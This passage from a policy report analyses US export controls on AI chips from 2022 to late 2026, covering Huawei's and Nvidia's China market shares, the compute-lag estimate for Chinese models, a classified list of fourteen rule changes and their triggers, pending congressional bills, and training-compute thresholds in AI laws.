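Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that the investment firm Bernstein projects Huawei will supply about half of China's AI chip market in 2026, while Nvidia's share will fall to about 8 percent from 39 percent in 2024. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* gives a similar forecast for the two US companies combined. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up with its orders.

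These shares probably overstate how far Chinese companies have moved off American technology. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia doesn't count as a sale in China, and forecasts of the legal market are unlikely to include smuggled chips. If Grunewald is right that such chips supply almost half of the country's compute, Nvidia's share of the computing Chinese developers do is several times its share of the market.

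US controls aren't the only reason for Nvidia's losses, because Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips. McGuire regards this as a negotiating tactic, and Rhodium regards it as part of a drive for self-reliance. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire analyzed a scenario in which Nvidia sold three million of them in 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

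The market goal looks secure outside China for now. The American Action Forum cites a Stanford University finding that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### Chinese models trail by months

The best AI model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap twice as long on cybersecurity tasks. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

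A rough calculation shows how much of a lag to expect from the compute gap alone. McGuire reports that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If the leader has r times as much compute as a rival, and the rival can train only what the leader could afford some time ago, the lag in years is

lag = ln(r) / ln(4.2)

With Rhodium's ratio of six, the lag is about 15 months. The measured gap is only three to seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way. Brookings describes how Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency because computing is scarce. They also train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, which Washington is trying to stop. And a company can put a large share of its chips into one training run while its rivals spread theirs over many, so national totals only roughly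 indicate how much computing goes into a single model.

In this model, each doubling of the compute ratio adds less than six months to the lag. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from six to twelve. Whether the added lag matters depends on how AI develops. Advocates of tight controls, including the AI company Anthropic, think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that a lead of months at that point could be decisive. Huang and others who favour looser rules see such a development as ordinary progress, in which case a six-month delay would matter little.

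### The case that the controls are working

McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind, and he considers its own plans the best evidence. The best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's when he wrote, and according to the companies' published roadmaps they will be 17 times as powerful in the second half of 2027. Huawei wants to make up for weaker chips by selling more of them, but McGuire calculates that even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. On assumptions generous to Huawei, he projects that its output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

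Chinese companies themselves complain of the shortage. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, has said repeatedly that access to compute is its biggest constraint, and the Hudson Institute reports similar statements from Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu, another developer, had to cap daily new subscriptions to its coding service at a fifth of the earlier number because its servers could not meet demand. The Asia Society concedes that Chinese companies have built competitive models with much less compute, but argues that training a good model takes far less compute than serving it to users around the world, and that the shortage hurts most in serving.

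Advocates also argue that the controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, much of it wasted. In their view, the controls only forced Chinese companies to use worse equipment earlier, while the AI market was taking shape.

CNAS (2026), which supports the controls, argues that chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies. If that is right, the controls cost Nvidia little while the shortage lasts, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere.

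The widening ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huawei's share would fall even without controls if Nvidia's output grew fast enough, and that output has been growing very fast. Complaints about shortages have the same problem, since American companies are short of chips too. The bottlenecks in HBM and EUV machines are better evidence, because Chinese companies want to buy these goods and the controls stop them.

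### The case that the controls are backfiring

Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia's were better and easy to get. Subsidies could pay for factories but could not provide customers who report faults and place large orders. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers those customers, and Huawei's orders for 2026 come from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. CSIS concludes that the controls limit China's short-term access to the best technology but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for autonomy.

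Critics think that the controls will not even secure the lead in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. Wessner, in the CSIS study *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (September 2026), accepts that they can delay China but argues that they cannot secure lasting US leadership without sustained investment at home. James Lewis's essay on satellites and encryption provides the historical precedents.

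The costs fall on US companies. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) summarises a European Commission study in which US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent while other countries stepped in. *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) reports on a US-China Business Council survey that also pointed to lost sales, though the survey covered tariffs as well as export controls.

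Some critics want to sell China more chips, and others want to keep renting them out. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue for renting in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. When a Chinese company rents American chips abroad, they argue, American companies get the profit, and the US government can see what the Chinese company is doing and cut off its access almost at once. The US has none of these advantages when the company uses Huawei chips instead.

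The critics' evidence has gaps too. Klement's figure for China's rising share of the world chip industry covers all kinds of chips from 2017 to 2023, so most of the period came before the AI controls. Huawei's sales show that Chinese companies now buy domestic chips, but supply limits those sales, and nobody has shown that the controls made supply grow faster than Beijing's subsidies alone would have. The small number of H200 deliveries weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent, because Beijing has so far been reluctant to accept the H200s.

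Rhodium's scenarios estimate how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use. These estimates provide a test of the strongest form of the backfire argument.

| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese companies renting from US cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, including on rental and smuggling | 17 times | 5 times |

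If the critics are completely right, strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese output and looser controls cause slow growth. Even then, the US lead in 2027 would be twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under looser ones, and by 2030 it would be fivefold under either. On these figures, strict controls never produce a smaller lead than looser ones.

But with a fivefold lead under the looser policy, much of China's compute would come from American chips that Washington could switch off. With the same lead under the strict policy, most of it would come from Chinese chips, which Washington could not control and which might become new competition in other markets. Which policy is better depends on whether the United States would ever switch the chips off, and on how much the years before 2030 matter.

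### Controls on tools have held better than controls on chips

The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, has concluded that the controls on chipmaking tools worked better than those on chips. The figures for 2026 support him. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China, while SMIC still works without EUV machines and at half of TSMC's density. Tools are easier to control because a chip factory needs only a small number of very large machines, which few companies make, while Nvidia sells millions of chips.

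The controls on memory fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US rules effectively closed the Chinese market. Huawei relied on its stockpile through 2025 and, in Epoch's model, will use up the rest in 2026. The rules therefore took more than a year to take full effect.

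The tool controls also have weaknesses. SMIC can still make 7-nanometre chips with older machines, and AI Frontiers reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, uses American and Japanese equipment. The tool controls are also the most likely to backfire in the long run, because Chinese toolmakers now have customers who cannot buy from their foreign competitors. If China produces its own EUV machine in the 2030s, critics will have a strong argument that the controls sped up its development.

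### Why more data does not settle the dispute

Estimates of the controls' effect depend heavily on how much compute China would have had without them, which nobody can observe and no future chip count will reveal. China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had received a fifth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, they would have gained computing power equal to about 4.6 million H100s, five times Huawei's output. If American demand or Chinese policy had held them to a twentieth, they would have gained 1.15 million, and diverted and rented chips may already make up much of that. Huawei could also have kept using TSMC without the controls. The controls look very effective under the first assumption and nearly useless under the second.

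Several of the goals also conflict. A fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to 8 percent can count as a success for officials who want to deny China compute, but it is a failure for those who want the world to run on American technology. US policy has moved between these aims, with the H200 decision in 2025 and a rule against remote rental in November 2026, so a result that met one year's goal could miss the next year's.

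The effects of the controls also take time to appear. Huawei relied on parts it had obtained before the rules tightened for much of its 2025 output, so that year's figures made the controls look weaker than they were. A new chip factory takes years to build, so if the controls are speeding up Chinese chipmaking, the clearest signs may not appear until the late 2020s. In 2026, analysts can judge how much the controls have delayed China, but can only guess how much they will help it catch up.

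Most sources of evidence on the controls have a stake in what it shows. Nvidia and the members of the US-China Business Council want to sell to China, Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, and Huawei wants to impress its customers and its government. The most useful statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes analysts who say that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who oppose the latest restrictions on rental, also give the highest estimate of smuggling.

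### What would show each side to be wrong

Few participants in this debate have said what result would change their minds, but several have made forecasts with dates, which can serve as tests.

| Observation | When | Whose case it would damage |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output reaches, say, 10 percent of Nvidia's computing power | By 2028 | Those who think the controls bind |
| SMIC mass-produces chips well beyond its current density, at good yields | Before 2030 | Those who think the controls bind |
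| Chinese models stay about three months behind although rental and smuggling fall sharply | 2027 | Those who think the controls protect the US lead in AI |
| Huawei stays near 1 to 2 percent after Chinese HBM output has grown | By 2028 | Those who think the controls speed up self-sufficiency |
| Beijing allows large purchases of US chips and Huawei still gains customers | At any time | Those who think selling chips keeps China dependent |

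McGuire has made the most testable forecasts. He predicted that Huawei's share of computing power would be 2 percent or less in 2027, and that Huawei would not release a chip better than the H200 until the end of that year. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which is above his central forecast of one million but below his high forecast of two million. Huawei's share of computing power is about what he predicted. If that share rose in 2027, he would find it hard to explain.

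The backfire argument is harder to test because its supporters seldom say when they expect China to become self-sufficient. If Huawei is still far behind in 2030, they can say the effect needs more time. Advocates of controls can also explain away unfavorable evidence. The Asia Society treats shortages in China as proof that the controls work and leaks as a reason to enforce them more strictly, so it would not count either scarce or plentiful chips as evidence against having controls.

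## How the AI chip rules have changed since 2022 and why

The United States made 14 substantial changes to its AI chip rules between October 2022 and November 2026, about one every three and a half months. Nine tightened the rules and five loosened them. The count includes regulations, licensing decisions and formal guidance that affected who could obtain AI chips, or the memory and machines used to make them. It excludes routine Entity List additions and deadline extensions, such as the eight extra months that BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers seeking approval.

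### Chips designed to fit under the limit

BIS released its first rules on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. It acted because the latest chips could train AI models that it thought had military uses. The rules initially restricted a chip only if it both reached the computing limit of 4,800, which still applies, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of data exchange mattered because companies train large models on thousands of linked chips.

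Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that stayed under one of the two limits. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also added the performance-density test and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS was responding to leakage, since chips of the kind it had meant to stop were reaching China, although Nvidia had broken no rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she expected to update the controls at least once a year.

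Nvidia then made the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold for the lower tier of control. Its memory delivered data faster than the H100's, which helps in running a trained model for many users. Because the limits are published, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell, so each rule shaped the next product, which then became a reason for the next rule.

### Four changes in the last months of the Biden administration

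BIS first loosened the rules in October 2024. It let data centres in certain countries apply once for approval, after which exporters could ship chips there without a separate licence each time, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS said this would reduce the licensing burden on industry while holding the data centres to high security standards.

The United States tightened the rules three more times between the November 2024 election and Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which took effect on 2 December, restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking tools. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment, because Chinese factories were still buying much of what they needed from other countries.

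BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply fully. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, the rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies needed no licence, most other countries could expect approval, and China and a few others could expect refusal. The rule also aimed to stop Chinese companies from using chips in offshore data centres, and it controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models.

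A day later BIS published the due diligence rule for contract chipmakers. TSMC had made processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, apparently without knowing who the real customer was. The rule required contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip fell under the AI controls unless they could show otherwise.

Leakage explains what these three rules contained, but they probably came so close together because of the election. An outgoing administration has a fixed deadline and will not have to deal with the complaints.

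### Dropping a rule without repealing it

On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule's deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau promised to publish a formal withdrawal and, later, a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, reported that BIS had called the requirements "burdensome". A new president had taken office, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies and allied governments had also objected to the rule.

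BIS did not formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule for 18 months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft for review that was meant to withdraw parts of the Diffusion Rule, then pulled it back within about two weeks, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

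The delay created a gap in the older controls. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported the resulting concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences.

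On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* attributes the guidance to questions from industry. BIS maintained that nothing had changed since 2023, but the guidance counts as a tightening in practice because sellers could no longer claim to be unsure whether the rule applied. It also counts as a response to leakage.

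### The H20 ban lasted three months

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government didn't need to change any limit, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion as a result.

The main trigger was again new technology. Running models for users had become a much larger part of AI computing, and the H20's fast memory made it better at that work than you would expect from its TPP. DeepSeek's success in January had also drawn attention to how much Chinese developers could do with the chips they were allowed to buy.

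On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The chip had not changed since April, but Washington and Beijing had negotiated a trade truce in which China agreed to release rare-earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chip decision to that deal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before the announcement. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Lutnick also defended the reversal by arguing that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

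### Trading controls for rare earths and revenue

At the end of September 2025, BIS tightened its blacklist by automatically applying it to companies at least half-owned by companies on the list. Without such a rule, a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary. China announced broad controls on rare earths on 9 October. After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year. China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the US rule after six weeks, too soon to learn whether it was working.

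In early December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The rule of 15 January 2026 carried this out. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the easier treatment appears to depend on a 25 percent tariff charged when the chips enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore goes first to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests the chip, and then to China. This detour probably exists because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

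Nvidia had designed products to fit the earlier rules, but officials evidently set the new TPP limit of 21,000 just above the level of an existing chip. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and BIS (2026) named it alongside the H200 as an example of a chip that qualified.

Nvidia had lobbied for access to the Chinese market throughout 2025, so industry pressure was the main trigger. Trump also told Xi about the decision, which suggests that trade diplomacy played some part.

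### An export control used on AI models

Commerce also used export controls against an AI developer. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but the analysis concluded that the government was running a licensing system in practice.

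The order is not among the 14 changes because it concerned models, not chips. Counting it would add one tightening and one loosening, 19 days apart. It also shows how quickly the executive branch can use this authority, and stop using it, without a vote or a published rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued its largest tightening of the chip rules under Trump on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new rule mainly targeted remote access. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent American chips in Malaysia that it was barred from buying.

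BIS narrowed that position, but the rule still requires no licence for the rental itself. A seller needs a licence to ship chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if an owner later starts using them this way.

The number of chips that 12 million TPP allows depends on the model:

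| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that add up to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | About 5,060 |
| H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 220 |

In B300s the limit is only 28 standard servers of eight chips each. To see what this could do, divide 12 million by 16, the bit length that developers often use in training. The result is 750,000 trillion operations a second at peak speed. Chips rarely sustain their peak, so assume that they run at a third of it for 100 days:

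⅓ × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but far less than today's leading models need. A Chinese company can still rent enough in one place for experiments or a modest service. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group that shares work as one system, so a company might rent below the limit at many unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training a large model, because its chips must exchange data constantly, but it would be workable for serving users.

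Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS cannot easily take back chips these data centres already own, so it warned that those without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

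The rule also requires licences to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick determined these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if sellers file regular reports. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, and that countries that tolerate evasion are threatened with import restrictions.

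Finally, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. By then the administration had adopted narrower versions of two of the rule's main ideas, limits on offshore data centres and licence requirements for countries where diversion was likely. It also kept some of the rule's text, including the provision that applies the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide.

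### How much the Megaspeed scandal mattered

Officials were working on limits on China's remote access to AI chips well before November. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported the idea on 31 August. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware), also from August, reported that companies might see a draft as soon as September. No rule came out in September or October.

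Political conditions then changed within two weeks. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Leaks after the election drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, reports followed that Commerce had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had for months held up a proposal to blacklist the company. Huang, who had ties to a Megaspeed executive, resigned from Nvidia. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS released the rule four days later, and on 23 November Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

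The scandal very likely explains how quickly the rule came, though it did not produce the idea. It may also explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, since they did so after the public criticism of Commerce. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Commerce had evidence about Megaspeed for months but acted only when the delay became embarrassing.

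### What triggered each change

The main trigger in the table is the reason without which the government probably would not have made the change. The last column gives a second reason where one clearly affected the change's content or timing.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First limits on chips and tools | Tighter | New technology | |
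| Oct 2023 | H800 loophole closed, more countries added | Tighter | Leakage | |
| Oct 2024 | Advance approval for data centres | Looser | Industry pressure | |
| Dec 2024 | Memory and more tools restricted | Tighter | Leakage | Change of president |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Leakage | Change of president |
| Jan 2025 | Checks by contract chipmakers | Tighter | Leakage | Change of president |
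| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | New technology | |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule no longer enforced | Looser | Change of president | Industry pressure |
| Jul 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Trade bargaining | Industry pressure |
| Sep 2025 | Blacklist extended to affiliates | Tighter | Leakage | |
| Nov 2025 | Affiliates change suspended | Looser | Trade bargaining | |
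| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Industry pressure | Trade bargaining |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter | Leakage | |
| Nov 2026 | Remote access and five countries | Tighter | Leakage | Scandal |

The totals are:

| Trigger | Main trigger, tighter | Main trigger, looser | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of leakage | 7 | 0 | 0 |
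| New technology | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry pressure | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trade bargaining | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Change of president | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Scandal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Another reader could classify several of these changes differently. The December 2024 rule responded to new technology as well as leakage, and Trump's trade war may have influenced the H20 ban. If every change with a second trigger were classified by that trigger instead of its main one, leakage would account for three changes instead of seven. But every loosening would still come from industry, trade or a change of president.

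### Controls have not only grown

CoCom's history suggests that control lists mostly grow. The chip rules fit that pattern under President Biden, who tightened them five times and loosened them once. Under Trump, four changes have tightened the rules and four have loosened them.

BIS also reversed or suspended three of the nine tightenings. It dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months, allowed H20 sales again after three and suspended the affiliates change after six weeks. Reagan reversed his Siberian pipeline sanctions as quickly, and in both cases the executive branch could act alone.

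The chips China may legally buy have become weaker, then stronger. In the year after October 2022, Nvidia could sell China a chip that calculated as fast as its best one. After October 2023, the best chip it could sell there without a licence was the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply to sell the H200, which has about 29 percent of the B300's TPP.

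The rules have also tightened without any new decision, because the main limit has stayed at a TPP of 4,800 since 2022 while chips have become faster. The H100, Nvidia's best chip that year, had a TPP 3.3 times the limit, and the B300's is more than 11 times. In the 1990s, ordinary desktops created pressure to raise the limits on computers. There has been less pressure to raise the chip limit because AI chips for data centres are specialised products. That could change once ordinary business computers reach a TPP of 4,800.

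### Relief has followed politics and trade

Research on sanctions finds that countries usually lift them because of their own politics or alliances, and less often because of results. The chip rules closely fit this pattern. None of the five decisions to loosen them followed an official finding that a control had failed or achieved its purpose. Two followed a trade deal. The H20 chip was as useful to China's armed forces in July 2025, when the US agreed to allow sales again, as it had been in April, when the US restricted them.

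Supporters of the H20 and H200 decisions did argue from results, however, saying that the bans were pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei. This argument may have persuaded Trump, and the trade talks may only have provided the occasion to act on it. But officials set no test for whether sales would keep China dependent on American chips, and they did not change the policy when purchases later fell.

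Evidence has influenced tightening much more than loosening. Officials made seven of the nine tightenings in response to chips, memory or tools getting past the controls. Around 2000, officials responded to similar evidence about computers by raising the limits. The difference may be reasonable, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips and BIS can pressure them, whereas anyone could buy a desktop computer in 2000. It also means that officials tend to respond to evidence of failure by extending the chip controls, and almost nothing that happens in China would count as a reason to end them.

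### Bills that would move decisions to Congress

Congress has so far left these choices to the executive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. Three similar bills got further in 2026. By July one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had entered the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China objected to all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

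The most detailed account is by Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access | Removes a choice, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips shipped abroad | Orders Commerce to act, but leaves it to choose the method |
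| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools in China | Gives allied countries 150 days to align their controls before the US acts |

In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill passed by the full House with one passed only by a Senate committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the final package on 3 December. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed. As of 5 December, negotiators had not yet released the final text, and none of the three chip bills was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text is likely to become law.

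The ban on Blackwell-class chips would change little trade at first, because BIS already refuses to license them for China. But it would remove the president's option of selling them as part of a deal, as he did with the H200. The 30-day review could be weaker than it sounds, because Congress has a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped a sale with it. To do so, it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

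The three bills would mostly restrict the president's power to loosen controls, as the Cuban embargo laws do, and leave him free to tighten them. The 18-month ban has an advantage over those laws because it sets a minimum period instead of a permanent prohibition, so Congress would be less likely to leave an outdated chip limit in statute for a decade, as it did with MTOPS. Whether the ban ends after 18 months would depend on the final text and on who holds office in mid-2028.

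Details in the bills could also slow their effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post on the version that passed a House committee in March, points out that it gave Commerce up to a year to require tracking. Commerce could also choose "periodic" inspections, which do not have to be unannounced, and a smuggler who knows the date can return the chips before the inspection. Nvidia has begun to act before any law requires it. At the end of November it said that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its chip-tracking software. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

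### Why lifting a ban may not bring the trade back

Washington has twice reopened chip sales to China, and both cases suggest that relief can come too late to revive them. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of it before the licence requirement. In the quarter that ended in October, after the ban was lifted, it sold about $50 million. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Few H200s have reached mainland China either, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them under licence.

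One reason is that the Chinese government's drive for self-reliance gives it an incentive to hold back demand for Nvidia's chips while Huawei expands, regardless of what Chinese AI companies prefer.

Buyers have reasons of their own not to return. Software written for Nvidia chips does not run on Huawei's without changes, so a company that has switched must pay again to switch back. It also has to consider the chance of another ban. Suppose that American chips are worth a more than Chinese ones over their lifetime, that switching back costs s, and that losing access to the American chips would cost l. If the chance of a new ban is p, the company returns only if

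a > s + p × l

With invented values of 100 for a, 40 for s and 200 for l, a company that has switched away from Nvidia returns only if it thinks the chance of a new ban is below 30 percent. A company that never switched doesn't have to pay s, so it stays with Nvidia as long as it thinks the chance is below 50 percent. If both put the chance at 40 percent, only the company that never switched uses Nvidia, so a short ban can cause a lasting loss of customers. Each reversal also raises p, even when it loosens the rules, because it shows how easily they change. This matches Cilizoglu's finding that companies return to a formerly sanctioned country only when they trust that the sanctions will not come back.

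The formula leaves out supply. Huawei's chips are scarce, and the continued smuggling and rental of American chips suggest that many Chinese companies think they are worth the risk. Nvidia also sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter. If Beijing changed its mind, some of the trade in AI chips would probably return quickly. Until then, an offer to lift the controls is worth less to China than it was in 2022, so Washington can get less in exchange for it.

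## How AI laws update their training-compute thresholds

Chip controls keep computing power from foreign buyers, while training-compute thresholds decide which domestic AI developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. A developer above the threshold may still train and sell its model, so these thresholds restrict companies much less than a licence requirement does. But each threshold is a fixed number that can go out of date, as the export limits on computers did in the 1990s.

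*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, treats thresholds as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what anyone can measure. Most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sets a sharp cutoff. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before they start training. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

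### Four thresholds and who can change them

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it | Deadline for review | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | None | Apparently not |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | 1 January 2027, then yearly | No |
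| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Legislature, and possibly a new state office | Unclear | Not yet in force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Commerce Secretary | No date, only "regular" updates | No, and the order is gone |

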